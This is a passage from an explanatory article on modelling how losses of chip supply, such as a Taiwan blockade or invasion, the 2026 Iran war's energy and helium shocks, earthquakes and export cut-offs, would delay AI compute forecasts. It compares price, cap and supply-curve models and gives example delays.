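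*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a fictional scenario from the same year, makes the opposite assumptions about both growth and shares. TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory during an invasion in late 2026, and new plants take more than four years to build, so compute has "a hard upper limit" until they are ready. The American president limits the percentage of chips that OpenBrain may use, to protect other industries. Superhuman AI doesn't arrive in that decade. The story takes its technical assumptions from *AI 2027* and changes only the politics, so it isn't independent evidence about chips.

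The two posts show how much a government's choice could matter. In the example, multiplying a developer's share by 2.5 exactly cancels the first drop in supply and saves 0.66 years. A rule that halved the developer's share would add half a year.

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* already counts chips, so a cap could be applied to it directly. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked the *AI 2027* team to revise the scenario for a war that cuts off America's supply of chips from Taiwan.

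### Choosing a model for each kind of loss

The price model works well for disruptions that raise costs without closing any plants. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examines one such disruption. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. That blocked about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%, and Taiwan generates 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas.

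TSMC could easily pay more for electricity, which cost it about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. If power prices doubled and the companies passed on the whole increase, a $40,000 chip for which Nvidia pays its suppliers $10,000 would cost about $300 more. In the example, a lasting price rise of that size delays the target by two days. Chipmakers could probably outbid other users of helium too. The price model would fail if Taiwan could not get enough gas at any price and had to ration electricity, though Epoch expects fabs to be the last industrial customers to lose power.

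A short blockade of Taiwan would stop chips from leaving the island but leave the plants intact, so a forecaster can enter it as a quantity cap that ends with the blockade. If compute stops growing for six months and then resumes from the same level, the target date slips by six months. If the plants make up the lost output afterwards, the date of a target two years away hardly changes. Entering the blockade as the lasting 2.5-fold price spike would instead give a delay of eight months, longer than the blockade itself. A blockade could still have a lasting effect by discouraging investment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that even the risk of a war could put companies off building in Taiwan, and a forecaster would enter that as slower growth in supply.

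Neither model fits well after a partial loss, such as an earthquake that destroys some logic fabs but spares packaging, because chip designers could outbid phone makers for some of the surviving wafers. A supply curve with a positive elasticity describes this better. Suppose the whole market's spending triples every year. With a supply elasticity of 1, the number of chips grows by a factor of 1.73 a year, and better chips raise the growth of compute to a factor of 2.3. Starting from the 63 units that such a market would supply after the loss, the run reaches its target after 3.9 years, a delay of 1.9 years. The delay is 1 year with an elasticity of 2, and 2.6 years with an elasticity of 0.5 if the rebuilding again takes four years.

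If the leading plants were destroyed, the cap would be the better model, at least for the first few years. A forecaster should focus mostly on the rebuild time and how fast the surviving plants can expand. The size of the loss also matters if it includes packaging. If only 10% of supply survived, in line with the 90% share of advanced packaging that Akimitsu gives for TSMC, the delay would be 4.9 years. Once Samsung and Intel could make redesigned chips in volume, a rising supply curve could replace the cap.

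The cause of the shutdown affects how long the cap should last. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list more than a dozen ways AI developers could lose TSMC's output. Sabotage or bombing would mean building new fabs. If the makers of chip-making tools disabled their software remotely, or engineers refused to work for an occupier, the buildings and machines might survive. Production could then recover sooner, but only after a political settlement.

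An export cut-off changes who can buy chips but not the world's supply of them. China might take over TSMC's plants intact and sell the chips only at home, or gain access to them in a peace deal, a risk that *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises. A single worldwide cap or price can't represent this, so the forecaster needs separate figures for each side, as in the OpenBrain and DeepCent simulation, with a cap on American developers and more chips for Chinese ones. The date when an American company reaches the target could then slip by years, while the date when any company does might slip much less. A price spike could still be the right way to model a small country that can import chips through a third country.
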